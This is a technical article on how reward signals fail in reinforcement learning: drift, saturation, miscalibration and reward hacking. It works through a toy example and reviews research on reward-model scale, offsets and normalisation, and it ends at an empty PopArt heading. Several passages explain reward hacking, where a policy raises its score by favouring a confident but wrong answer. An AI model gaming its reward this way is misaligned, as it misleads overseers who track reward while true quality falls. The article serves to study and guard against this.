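# Reward drift and saturation in reinforcement learning

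## How a reward changes a model, and four ways the signal fails

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The model produces an answer or a sequence of moves, and a scoring procedure gives the result a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Researchers have trained game-playing agents and simulated robots this way, and developers of language models now use it as a standard stage of training.

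The algorithm responds only to differences between rewards, so a score of 7 is informative only when compared with another score or an average. Reward drift is a change during training in the offset of the rewards (a constant added to all of them), their scale (a factor that multiplies them) or their ranking of the model's answers. Saturation occurs when the answers the model is likely to give all receive nearly the same reward. Two further faults, miscalibration and reward hacking, can look much the same on a training chart but have different causes.

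### From a score to an update

The model in training is the policy. Formally it is a probability distribution π(y | x) over the possible answers y to a prompt x, and its shape depends on the model's adjustable parameters, θ. One answer sampled from the policy is a rollout. For a game-playing agent a rollout is a whole trajectory of observations and actions; for language models many programs simply treat the entire answer as one action. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, builds the whole family of methods from one update rule, the policy gradient. For a single rollout it is:

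change in θ = α · A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make answer y more likely. The learning rate α is a positive number that sets the general step size. The advantage A = r − b is the reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the sampled answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. A larger advantage in either direction moves the parameters further.

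The baseline is an estimate of the reward the policy would ordinarily get. It may be a running average of recent rewards, the prediction of a second network, or the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. Suppose three answers score 7, 8 and 9. With a baseline of zero, every sampled answer gets a large upward push, and the better ones gain on the others only because their push is a little larger. With a baseline of 8, the answer that scored 7 gets a downward push. Averaged over many samples, both baselines give the same update, because probabilities must sum to one and so an equal push on every answer cancels out. A real training step uses only a few samples, and there subtracting a good baseline greatly reduces noise.

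Most of the experiments on language models use one of two algorithms built on this rule. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a separately trained value network and stops rewarding a change in an answer's probability once that change passes a set limit. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not use a value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. Either algorithm can include a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model (usually a frozen copy from before this stage), as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions. Lambert notes that many recent runs on reasoning tasks leave the penalty out.

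### Where the scores come from

The scorer is whatever produces the reward, and three kinds are in use. The simplest is a program. *Soft-SVeRL*, a 2026 paper on training without reference answers, describes the usual case, in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. It also counts unit tests for computer code among such checkers. These rewards are called verifiable rewards. They are exact, but Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) point out in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* that they exist only where there is something to check against. They are mostly unavailable for proofs, partial credit and open-ended writing.

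For such tasks, developers can train a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons to give any answer a numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this method on Atari games and simulated robots. People watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred. A network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. For language models, people instead compare two written answers to the same prompt, and the reward model is usually itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number.

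The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores imply a preference rate of 50 per cent. A lead of 1 implies 73 per cent, a lead of 2 implies 88 and a lead of 3 implies 95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the recorded pairs. A pair whose chosen answer already leads by 3 has a loss of about 0.05 and hardly changes the network, while a pair whose chosen answer trails by 1 has a loss of about 1.31 and changes it a lot.

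As the lead grows, the rate predicted by the plain formula approaches 100 per cent, but people still make mistakes no matter how obvious the comparison is. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that a person answers at random.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how two leading reward models, Skywork V1 and ArmoRM, scored answers to the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −21.9 to Martina Hingis, a wrong answer. ArmoRM gave the same answers 0.084 and 0.031.

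The last kind of scorer is a language model acting as judge. It receives written instructions and one or more answers, and returns a score or a verdict. It does not need a training set of comparisons, though some developers train models specially for judging. Recent systems rely heavily on judges. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, the developers of DeepSeek-V4 replaced separate reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers against a written rubric, while for Kimi K3 a judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of paired comparisons. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a similar practice for GLM-5, with criteria such as instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues.

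Different kinds of scorers are often used together. The training report *Thomson* (2026) describes using judges for open-ended qualities and programs for everything a program can check. It also notes that a judge may score the same answer differently on different occasions, so part of the spread of scores within a group is noise.

The designers want to measure the quality of the answer, which is called the true reward. None of these scorers measures it exactly, so their outputs are proxies for it. Nobody can observe the true reward directly in ordinary training, though one can specify it in an invented example.

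### Four answers to one prompt

Suppose a model samples four answers to the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" Answer A explains correctly and clearly that water expands as it freezes, which makes ice less dense. Answer B says only that ice is less dense, which is correct but doesn't explain why. Answer C is muddled, saying that ice is lighter than water without mentioning volume. Answer D is long and confident but wrongly claims that cold drives objects upwards.

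Suppose A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1, scaled so that the Bradley-Terry formula gives readers' actual preferences. Then 73 per cent of readers prefer A to B, and 95 per cent prefer A to D. Early in training, the scorer returns exactly these rewards. The group's mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

Suppose the policy can give only these four answers, each with a probability of 25 per cent. It stores one adjustable number per answer. An answer's probability is the exponential of its number divided by the sum of all four exponentials. With a learning rate of 1, one policy-gradient step averaged over the four rollouts adds a quarter of each answer's advantage to its number. The table shows each answer's score and, after the arrow, its new probability. Each column is a separate case in which every answer starts at 25 per cent.

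| Answer | True reward | Early in training | Drift | Saturation | Miscalibration | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, clear) | 2 | 2 → 35% | 10 → 56% | 3.03 → 25% | 5 → 53% | 2 → 25% |
| B (correct, thin) | 1 | 1 → 27% | 7 → 26% | 3.01 → 25% | 1 → 20% | 1 → 19% |
| C (muddled) | 0 | 0 → 21% | 4 → 12% | 2.99 → 25% | 0 → 15% | 0 → 15% |
| D (confident, wrong) | −1 | −1 → 17% | 1 → 6% | 2.97 → 25% | −1 → 12% | 4 → 41% |
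| Average before the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

In the drift column, every score is three times its early value, plus 4. The ranking is unchanged, but the advantages have tripled, so the policy moves as if the learning rate had tripled. The added 4 does no harm here because subtracting the group's mean removes it. But in a run that samples one answer per prompt and still subtracts the old average of 0.5, answer D would have an advantage of +0.5, and that step would make D more likely even though it is the worst answer. A change in ranking also counts as drift, although this column does not show one.

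A fixed reward model returns the same score for the same text, so drift requires a change in either the reward model or the text it scores. Christiano and colleagues kept fitting their reward model to new comparisons while the agent learned, so the reward for identical behaviour could change during a run. The policy also writes different answers as training proceeds, and the reward model may score these with a different offset and scale. If drift arises this way, the drift column describes four new answers of the same quality as the old ones.

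Saturation leaves the ranking intact as well, but the gaps have shrunk to a fiftieth of their early size. The probabilities move by about a tenth of a percentage point, and to the nearest per cent they do not move at all. A program that returns only 0 or 1 makes the case absolute. If all four answers pass, or all four fail, the result is a uniform group: every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. (A KL penalty, where there is one, still acts.)

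A reward model is miscalibrated when the gaps between its scores imply preference rates that differ from those of actual readers. For scores meant as probabilities of success, Agnihotri and Kapoor give the corresponding definition of calibration, under which, for example, about 80 per cent of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. In the miscalibration column, the scorer has raised A from 2 to 5 and left the other scores unchanged. A's lead over B now implies that 98 per cent of readers prefer A, when only 73 per cent do. The answers are still ranked correctly, but the inflated score raises the mean to 1.25, which puts B below average. The update therefore makes B, a correct answer, less likely, whereas the accurate scores made it more likely.

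In the last column the scorer gives 4 to answer D, perhaps because long and confident answers did well in the comparisons it learned from. This wrong score does no damage unless the policy writes such answers. When it does, the result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward by means that do not raise the true reward. One step raises the probability of D from 25 to 41 per cent. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same task. Lambert explains that in reward hacking the policy does get better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward was the wrong measure.

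The four failures can occur separately. If the scorer starts adding 4 to every score, the scores drift, but every implied preference rate stays correct. If the policy has learned to write only answers like A, a perfect scorer gives each of them 2, so the signal saturates even though the scorer has no fault. A scorer can also be miscalibrated throughout training without drifting. Reward hacking is harder to separate from miscalibration, since a high score for D also implies a false preference rate. But calibration is an average over many answers. If answers that score 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time, one in five is still wrong, and a policy that learns to produce mainly the wrong ones can hack a scorer that was well calibrated when training began.

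More often, these failures occur together. The stretched scores in the drift column are also miscalibrated, because A's lead over B now implies a 95 per cent preference for A. The squeezed scores in the saturation column are miscalibrated in the opposite direction and imply a near tie. A policy that produces only answers like D, all of which score 4, is both hacked and saturated, because its own samples no longer provide any signal that would move it away from those answers.

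The average reward, which people usually watch during training, does not distinguish these cases. In the table, it is above its early value of 0.5 under all four failures, although the answers are no better than before. Following the curve a little further does not help either. In the reward-hacking column, one update raises the average measured reward from 1.75 to 2.32, while the average true reward falls from 0.50 to 0.28.

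## Why a learned reward has no fixed unit

In the drift column of the ice example, every score is three times its early value, plus 4. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ in this way even if neither is faulty. The Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the offset of the scores and only weakly constrains their scale, so both depend on incidental features of the training run.

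### The offset

Take any reward r(x, y) and add a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the answer. The gap between two answers to the same prompt is then

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The loss depends only on the gaps between the rewards of answers to the same prompt. Adding any function c of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves the loss unchanged, and no number of further comparisons can favour one version of the reward over the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives this as a proposition and adds that a reward model is therefore not an absolute measuring device. For example, c could add 5 to every answer to a physics prompt and subtract 20 from every answer to a cooking prompt without changing the rankings within each prompt. If an answer about ice scores 3 and an answer about bread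 scores 1, the loss gives no reason to think the answer about ice is better.

In practice a single network scores the answers to all prompts, and its offsets are nonzero and at least partly systematic. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined six reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2, a collection of answers with human ratings. Differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 per cent of the variance in the models' scores, but about zero per cent of the variance in the human ratings. Thresholds also carried over poorly from one collection to another. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30 per cent of the answers in one part of the older HelpSteer collection kept 46 to 60 per cent of those in HelpSteer2.

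The paper's main experiment suggests that the offset is worth keeping. It pooled 1,512 answers to 378 HelpSteer prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. The kept answers had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random choice. The experiment then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve other answers to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt, yet the average rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, with the largest drop for a model trained on pairs. Some HelpSteer prompts have better answers on average than others, and the offsets evidently track this in part, although a pairwise loss does not train them to.

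A loss that compares scores directly with ratings constrains the offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer with and without a term that matches each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the models with the term selected answers rated 0.118 points higher. The models without it did slightly better on the usual test of a reward model, correctly ranking 76.1 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt, against 75.3 per cent. Choosing a model by that test would therefore have led to lower-rated answers.

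### The scale

Multiplying the scores does change the gaps, and with them the loss. But the unit in which the gaps are measured is a convention. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a more general model in which random noise of scale s blurs each comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))/s))

Bradley-Terry is the case s = 1. Doubling both s and every score would give the same probabilities.

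With s set to 1, disagreement among the labels determines the gap. If 90 per cent of the people who compare A with B choose A, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(0.9/0.1), which is 2.2. The best gap is 1.1 if 75 per cent choose A, and 4.6 if 99 per cent do. Careless labelling therefore shrinks the gap even when the answers are no closer in quality. The gap also depends on the assumed form of the noise. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, in which case the same 90 per cent implies a gap of 2.8.

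Suppose each pair has a single label and the network is large enough to rank every recorded pair correctly. Statisticians call such data separable. Multiplying all the scores by a number greater than 1 widens every gap in the right direction, so every term of the loss falls. The loss on a pair is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.13 at 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8. No finite scale minimizes the loss, so the scores keep spreading apart for as long as training lasts. They spread more slowly over time, because a pair with a wide gap barely changes the network. In the simplest case, with one adjustable gap and plain gradient descent, training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the gap.

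How far training stretches the reward then depends on settings such as the number of passes through the data and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages large parameters or outputs). Christiano and colleagues adjusted their regularisation until the loss on held-out comparisons was between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a sensible guard against overfitting, but it also helps to set the size of the reward, and there is no reason the reward should be that size.

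### The scale and the KL penalty

Larger scores mean larger advantages and so larger steps. Where there is a KL penalty, they also change the policy that training is heading for. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible answers, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

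π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z equal to the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Put this in place of r(y) in the objective, and π_ref cancels:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

Only the last term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*, which is the reference probability times exp(r/β), rescaled to sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. The formula holds for both learned and verifiable rewards, though the paper cautions that PPO and GRPO optimise only approximations to this objective.

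The reward appears in the solution only as r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, the better one scores 1 more, and β is 0.5. The best policy then favours the better answer by exp(1/0.5), or 7.4 to 1, which gives it a probability of 88 per cent. If the reward model had trained for longer and the gap between the two scores had grown to 2, the odds would be exp(2/0.5), or 55 to 1, and the probability would be 98 per cent. The penalty would restrain the policy half as strongly, even though β was still 0.5.

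A reward scale that is wrong on only some prompts can still matter, because the same penalty coefficient β is normally used for all of them. If good and bad answers differ in reward by 1 on writing prompts and by 4 on arithmetic prompts, a β that gives the worse writing answer a 12 per cent chance gives the worse arithmetic answer about a 0.03 per cent chance.

Doubling the rewards and halving β lead to the same best policy, but they can give different results if training stops before reaching it. Doubling the rewards changes the objective from r − β KL to 2r − β KL, which equals 2[r − (β/2) KL]. Under plain gradient descent, this is the same as halving β and doubling the learning rate. These effects are also entangled in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss for a pair is log(1 + exp(−βΔ)), where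 Δ is how much training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β here is the KL coefficient divided by the annotators' noise scale, so the arbitrary unit remains even without an explicit reward.

In theory, a smaller β lets a DPO policy move further from its reference, but it also shrinks the gradient, which is multiplied by β. Kruzhilov trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final divergence from the reference rose from 0.54 per token at a β of 0.01 to 0.83 at 0.002, as the theory predicts. At still smaller values of β, the policy stayed close to the reference because the updates were too small to move it far.

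### When the best policy stays the same

The table shows which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy unchanged. In the table, k is a positive constant other than 1.

| Change to the reward | Without a KL penalty | With a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Add any function of the prompt to each answer's score | Same policy | Same policy |
| Multiply the total reward by k | Same policy | Same as replacing β with β/k |
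| Multiply one of several added rewards by k | Policy can change | Policy can change |
| Add a constant at every step, all episodes equally long | Same policy | Same policy |
| Add a constant at every step, episodes of variable length | Policy can change | Policy can change |

Many training runs add a learned score to other rewards, so the scale of that score can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer gets 2 for helpfulness and 0 for brevity, and another gets 1 and 1.5. The second answer wins by 2.5 to 2. If the helpfulness scores are doubled, the first wins by 4 to 3.5. The wider scale gives helpfulness more weight, even though nobody decided that it should count for more. Adding a constant to either component for both answers would not change which one wins.

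Adding a constant to the reward becomes harmful when the reward arrives at every step and the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Suppose a game-playing agent can earn 10 points in 5 steps or 12 points in 10 steps, after which the game ends. The longer route is better, but subtracting 1 from the reward at each step changes the totals to 5 and 2, which makes the shorter route better. Adding a large positive constant at each step would instead encourage the agent to prolong the game. Language-model training mostly avoids this problem by giving one reward for the whole answer, though a constant positive reward for each token would favour longer answers.

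When a reward is learned from comparisons of video clips, the score of a clip is the sum of the rewards at its steps. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used clips of exactly 25 steps in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Because the clips are equally long, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both scores by the same amount and cancels in the loss. The comparisons therefore can't determine the constant, yet the best policy can depend on it, because it changes the total reward of a long game more than that of a short one.

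A constant offset in the reward at each step can slow learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) explain in *Return-based Scaling* that the offset forces a value network to estimate how much of the episode is left as well as how well the agent is doing. In the Atari game Skiing, which gives large negative rewards at every step, a network with the usual starting value near zero could take 500 million frames to get its average prediction right. Starting predictions near the observed average removed this delay, and the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames.

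### What the Adam optimiser cancels

The reward's scale may matter little in practice, because hardly anyone trains large networks with plain gradient descent. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the recent size of that parameter's gradient. Multiplying the loss by 10 makes both the gradient and the estimate ten times larger, so the step stays the same.

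Schaul and colleagues provide evidence for this. They trained agents on 57 Atari games, whose loss scales can differ by ten orders of magnitude, with and without a method that divides each prediction error by its typical size. The method made no meaningful difference to the performance of an agent that learned a single value function, and they attribute this to Adam. Records from 12 of the games support that explanation, because updates were all roughly the same size once the loss exceeded about 1. They tried to test the explanation directly by replacing Adam with plain gradient descent, but the agents then played at about the level of chance at every learning rate they tried.

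In the same records, the updates shrank along with the loss once it fell below about 1. Adam adds a small constant, ε, to the estimate it divides by, and the division no longer compensates once gradients are small compared with ε. These runs used an ε of 0.001, while the main experiments used one millionth, which would put this threshold much lower. Kruzhilov found the corresponding effect in DPO, where a variant of Adam hid the influence of β on step size until β became very small.

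Adam also cannot correct the relative sizes of several losses that share a network, because it receives only their combined gradient. Schaul and colleagues trained a second agent to learn ten value functions at once, with different time horizons and with clipped and unclipped rewards. Without their correction, this agent did about as well as the one that learned a single value function. They ran only one seed per game, but the correction improved performance greatly across the 57 games.

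Their agents learned values and had no KL penalty, so applying the result to language models is an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. Adam cancels a constant factor on the whole loss, which is the least troublesome kind. But it receives the reward term and the KL term as a single gradient, so it doesn't change the ratio r/β or correct any imbalance between prompts in the same batch or between added rewards. It also takes time to adjust to a sudden change in scale. With the setting Schaul and colleagues used, Adam's running estimate averages over roughly the last thousand updates, and the steps are the wrong size until it catches up.

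### Early fixes

Researchers who trained agents on learned rewards immediately had to choose a unit. Christiano and colleagues shifted and scaled the reward model's output to have zero mean and a constant standard deviation. They describe this as a typical preprocessing step that is particularly apt here because the comparisons leave the position of the rewards "underdetermined". Their reward was the average of several networks, each trained on a different sample of the comparisons, and they normalised each network before averaging. Otherwise, a network with a wide scale would have had more influence on the average than the others.

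Ibarz and colleagues used the same kind of reward on nine Atari games, but with an agent that learns values. They were also more exact about the scale. Every 100,000 agent steps, they re-normalised the reward model to zero mean and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the clips annotated so far. They chose 0.05 by trial and error and report that it was important for stability, since deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward. The agent also learned from past observations stored without rewards. The current reward model scored these afresh, so rewards for old and new experience were always in the same unit.

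This procedure keeps the reward's scale constant on the annotated clips. It does not guarantee the same spread on the agent's current behavior, which may differ from those clips. Other methods, such as PopArt, track the statistics of the agent's own learning targets during training.

### A penalty on the batch mean

All these fixes act on the scores after the reward model has produced them. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead change how the reward model is trained. They address reward models that keep improving on data like their training data but stagnate or get worse on new prompts and new styles of answer. They trace this problem to extreme scores, and the extreme scores to the network's internal representation.

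A reward model built on a language model computes a long list of numbers for each answer, its hidden state h, and takes the dot product with a single weight vector W. The score is therefore

r = ‖W‖ · ‖h‖ · cos ψ

where ψ is the angle between the two vectors. Hong and colleagues trained four reward models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, with four seeds each, and found that the length of W stayed close to its starting value of 1. The stretching had to come from the hidden states. Over training, the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected answers grew, and so did its spread, with a long tail of very large values. Their hypothesis is that this dispersion is the main cause of poor performance on new data.

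One remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss. The penalty is the square of the mean score over all the answers in a training batch, multiplied by a small weight (0.001 in the main experiments).

Testing the penalty required a known true reward, so another reward model, ArmoRM, was used as a stand-in. It labelled 51,200 training pairs, with answers written by 17 language models. The hardest test used new prompts and answers from four new models, and was scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The penalty raised τ for all four reward models, by between 0.001 and 0.024. The largest gain was on Qwen2.5 3B, from 0.587 to 0.611. Accuracy on familiar prompts and models hardly changed.

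Of the three other losses compared, one that pushed scores further apart did worse than the plain loss throughout, as the hypothesis predicts. Another, which capped the gap between scores, gave mixed results. The third, which removed the size of the scores altogether, did worst, which suggests that size carries some information the reward model needs.

They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the Qwen2.5 3B reward models. The ArmoRM score stopped improving in the second half of training with the plain reward model but kept rising with the penalised one.

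For a more realistic test they trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the Skywork preference data and compared it with Skywork's own released model. RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model can detect subtle differences, gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Weight of the penalty | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Skywork's model) | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
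| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving total accuracy unchanged. Hong and colleagues defend this trade-off by citing the benchmark's makers, who found that accuracy on hard pairs better predicts how the trained policy performs. The policy trained with the 0.001 version won 9.02 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test judged by GPT-4 and corrected for length, against 8.41 per cent with Skywork's model. The paper's headline gain of 7 per cent is this 0.6-point difference in relative terms. The answers were also 39 per cent shorter, which is a more striking change.

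The reason the penalty works is less clear. A pair with scores of +10 and −10 has a mean of zero and incurs no penalty, so the penalty does not directly limit the gap between scores. Hong and colleagues argue that it restrains outliers, and they give a gradient that pushes each answer in proportion to its own score. But the gradient of the penalty they define is proportional to the batch mean and equal for every answer in the batch. Averaged over random batches, such a penalty pulls the overall offset to zero and weakly shrinks the differences in offset between prompts. It therefore acts on the offsets, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free, and does not fix the scale. They did measure less dispersion in the hidden states, but the formula does not explain it in the way they propose.

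The solution π\* also raises a problem for the policy experiments. Average rewards rose from about −11 to −5 in the run with Skywork's model, but stayed between about −1 and 1 with the penalised model. The difference in offset is harmless, but the scores also appear to have differed in spread, and both runs used a β of 0.05. At that β, a reward gap of only 0.1 gives odds of 88 to 12. If the penalised model's gaps were narrower, its policy trained under a stronger effective KL penalty, which may account for some of the benefit. Runs with β adjusted to the spread of each model's scores would test this.

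## Reward drift and rescaling with running statistics

A unit that suits the start of a training run can be wrong by the end. In the drift column of the ice example, rewards that began between −1 and 2 ended between 1 and 10. Before correcting such a change, developers need to know whether the scorer changed or the policy began to produce different answers while the scorer stayed the same.

Scorers change when developers retrain a reward model on new comparisons, replace the judge with a newer model or edit its rubric. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, the scorer changes by design. A network learns to tell an expert's demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and the policy earns more reward for behaviour that the network classifies as the expert's. The network and the policy train in alternation, so the reward function changes every round.

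Drift can be just as large with a fixed scorer. The rules of an Atari game never change, but an agent collects more points as it improves. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) tracked the average return (the discounted sum of future rewards) while one agent learned 57 games. The average rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber but never passed 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q\*bert, it changed by several orders of magnitude within the run.

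### Rescoring saved answers

Rescoring a set of prompts and answers saved at the start of training can show whether reward drift comes from the scorer or the policy. The texts are fixed, so if their scores change between regular checks, the scorer has changed. If their scores stay constant while the average training reward rises, the policy's answers have changed.

The saved scores also show what kind of change occurred. Suppose the saved set is the four ice answers. If their scores change as in the drift column, a straight line with a slope of 3 and an intercept of 4 fits the new scores against the old ones exactly, and the ranking is unchanged. If they score 2, 1, 0 and 4, no line with a positive slope fits, because the worst answer now has the highest score.

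If a judge gives varying scores to the same text, scoring the saved set several times on the first day shows how much the scores vary by chance. Only a larger change counts as drift. The saved set can also go out of date, because a retrained reward model might score all the old answers as before but score the policy's new style quite differently. The set therefore needs new answers from time to time, each stored with its score when added.

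When both the answers and the scorer have changed, scoring the new answers with a saved copy of the old scorer shows how much each contributed to the change in average reward. Suppose the average has risen from 0.5 to 5.5, and the old scorer gives the new answers an average of 2.5. Then 2 points of the rise come from the answers and 3 from the scorer. The test does not show whether the new answers are better, because a policy that has learned to exploit a fixed reward model also leaves the saved scores unchanged.

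### How drift misleads a value network

PPO and many game-playing agents use a value network's prediction as the baseline. The network learned from earlier rewards, so after a sudden drift its predictions are still on the old reward scale.

In the drift column, the average score jumps from 0.5 to 5.5. Answer C now scores 4, below the new average, so it should become less likely. But if the value network predicts 0.5 at first and closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each training step, C's advantage stays positive for the first 12 steps, and each time the policy samples C, the update makes it more likely. If the scores had dropped instead, good answers would have had negative advantages.

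An equal error in every advantage cancels out over many samples, so it only adds noise. GRPO avoids this noise because it computes a new mean for every group.

The error no longer cancels when the algorithm uses the value network to estimate rewards that have not yet arrived, as many game-playing agents do. Suppose one move earns 4 points and ends the game, while another earns 1 point and leads to a position worth 5 more. The second move is better, with a total of 6. If all rewards then double, the first move earns 8, while the second earns 2 and the value network still predicts 5 for the rest, for an estimated total of 7. The agent therefore learns to prefer the worse move until the value network has learned the new scale.

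A change of scale also disturbs the training of the value network. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to its lower layers are proportional to the prediction error multiplied by the last layer's weights, and both grow with the size of the targets. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples these updates, "for no clear reason", as *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) puts it.

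### Reward clipping

The first widely used remedy was to limit rewards to a fixed range. DQN, the DeepMind agent that reached human-level scores on many Atari games in 2015, treated every reward above 1 as 1 and every reward below −1 as −1. This let DeepMind use the same settings for every game.

Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 does nothing in Pong, where every reward is already in that range. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25, but clipping makes both worth 1. An agent trained on clipped rewards maximises how often it scores, regardless of how many points it gets each time. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bowling game with a single throw, where the reward is the number of pins that fall. After clipping, every throw that knocks down at least one pin is optimal.

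Clipping worked well anyway, because frequent scoring is a good strategy in many Atari games. When Schaul and colleagues compared several ways of handling scale in an agent with one value function, clipping gave a clearly higher mean score than the others. This advantage comes from how people designed arcade games, and there is no reason to expect it when the rewards come from a learned reward model.

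Clipping rewards does not stop drift, because returns also depend on how often the agent earns rewards. If an agent earns a clipped reward of 1 once every 100 steps, and later once every 10, its returns grow about tenfold. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical gradient size on each of 57 games. Across the middle 95 per cent of games, it varied by more than six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and by almost four with clipped rewards.

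### Running mean and standard deviation

A less destructive remedy is to keep an estimate of the current offset and scale and remove both. For each new target Y, which may be a reward or a return, the program updates a running mean m and a running mean square v, and computes the standard deviation s from them:

m ← (1 − η)m + ηY

v ← (1 − η)v + ηY²

s = √(v − m²)

The learner then uses (Y − m)/s in place of Y. The tracking rate η, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older values of Y lose weight in the estimates. Hessel and colleagues used 0.0003, which averages over roughly the last 3,300 updates.

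In the ice example, the correction is exact once the running estimates have caught up with the drift. The early scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so answer A has a normalised score of 1.34. After the drift, the mean is 5.5 and the standard deviation is 3.35, so A's score of 10 also normalises to 1.34.

While the running estimates are catching up, they can also overstate the spread. Suppose the scorer adds 5 to every score and changes nothing else. When the estimates are halfway between their old and new values, the true spread is still 1.12, but s is 2.74 because the jump in the mean inflates it. Updates based on differences between normalised scores are then only 41 per cent of their proper size.

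The order of operations matters too. If the program updates the statistics before it normalises the target, the result stays within ±√((1 − η)/η), however large the target is. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove this bound, which is about ±100 for an η of 0.0001. If the program normalises first, a single reward far larger than any before it can cause an enormous update. Schaul and colleagues warn that this mistake is easy to make in distributed systems, where one process collects experience and another learns from it.

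When the reward model changes at known times, a program can recompute the reward's mean and standard deviation after each change instead of waiting for a running average to adjust. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, it can do this by scoring a recent batch of behaviour after each update of the reward network, then using the new statistics until the next update. Ibarz and colleagues did much the same with their learned Atari reward, on a fixed schedule. Because these rewards are given at every step, subtracting the mean can change the best policy, so dividing by the standard deviation alone is safer.

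### PopArt

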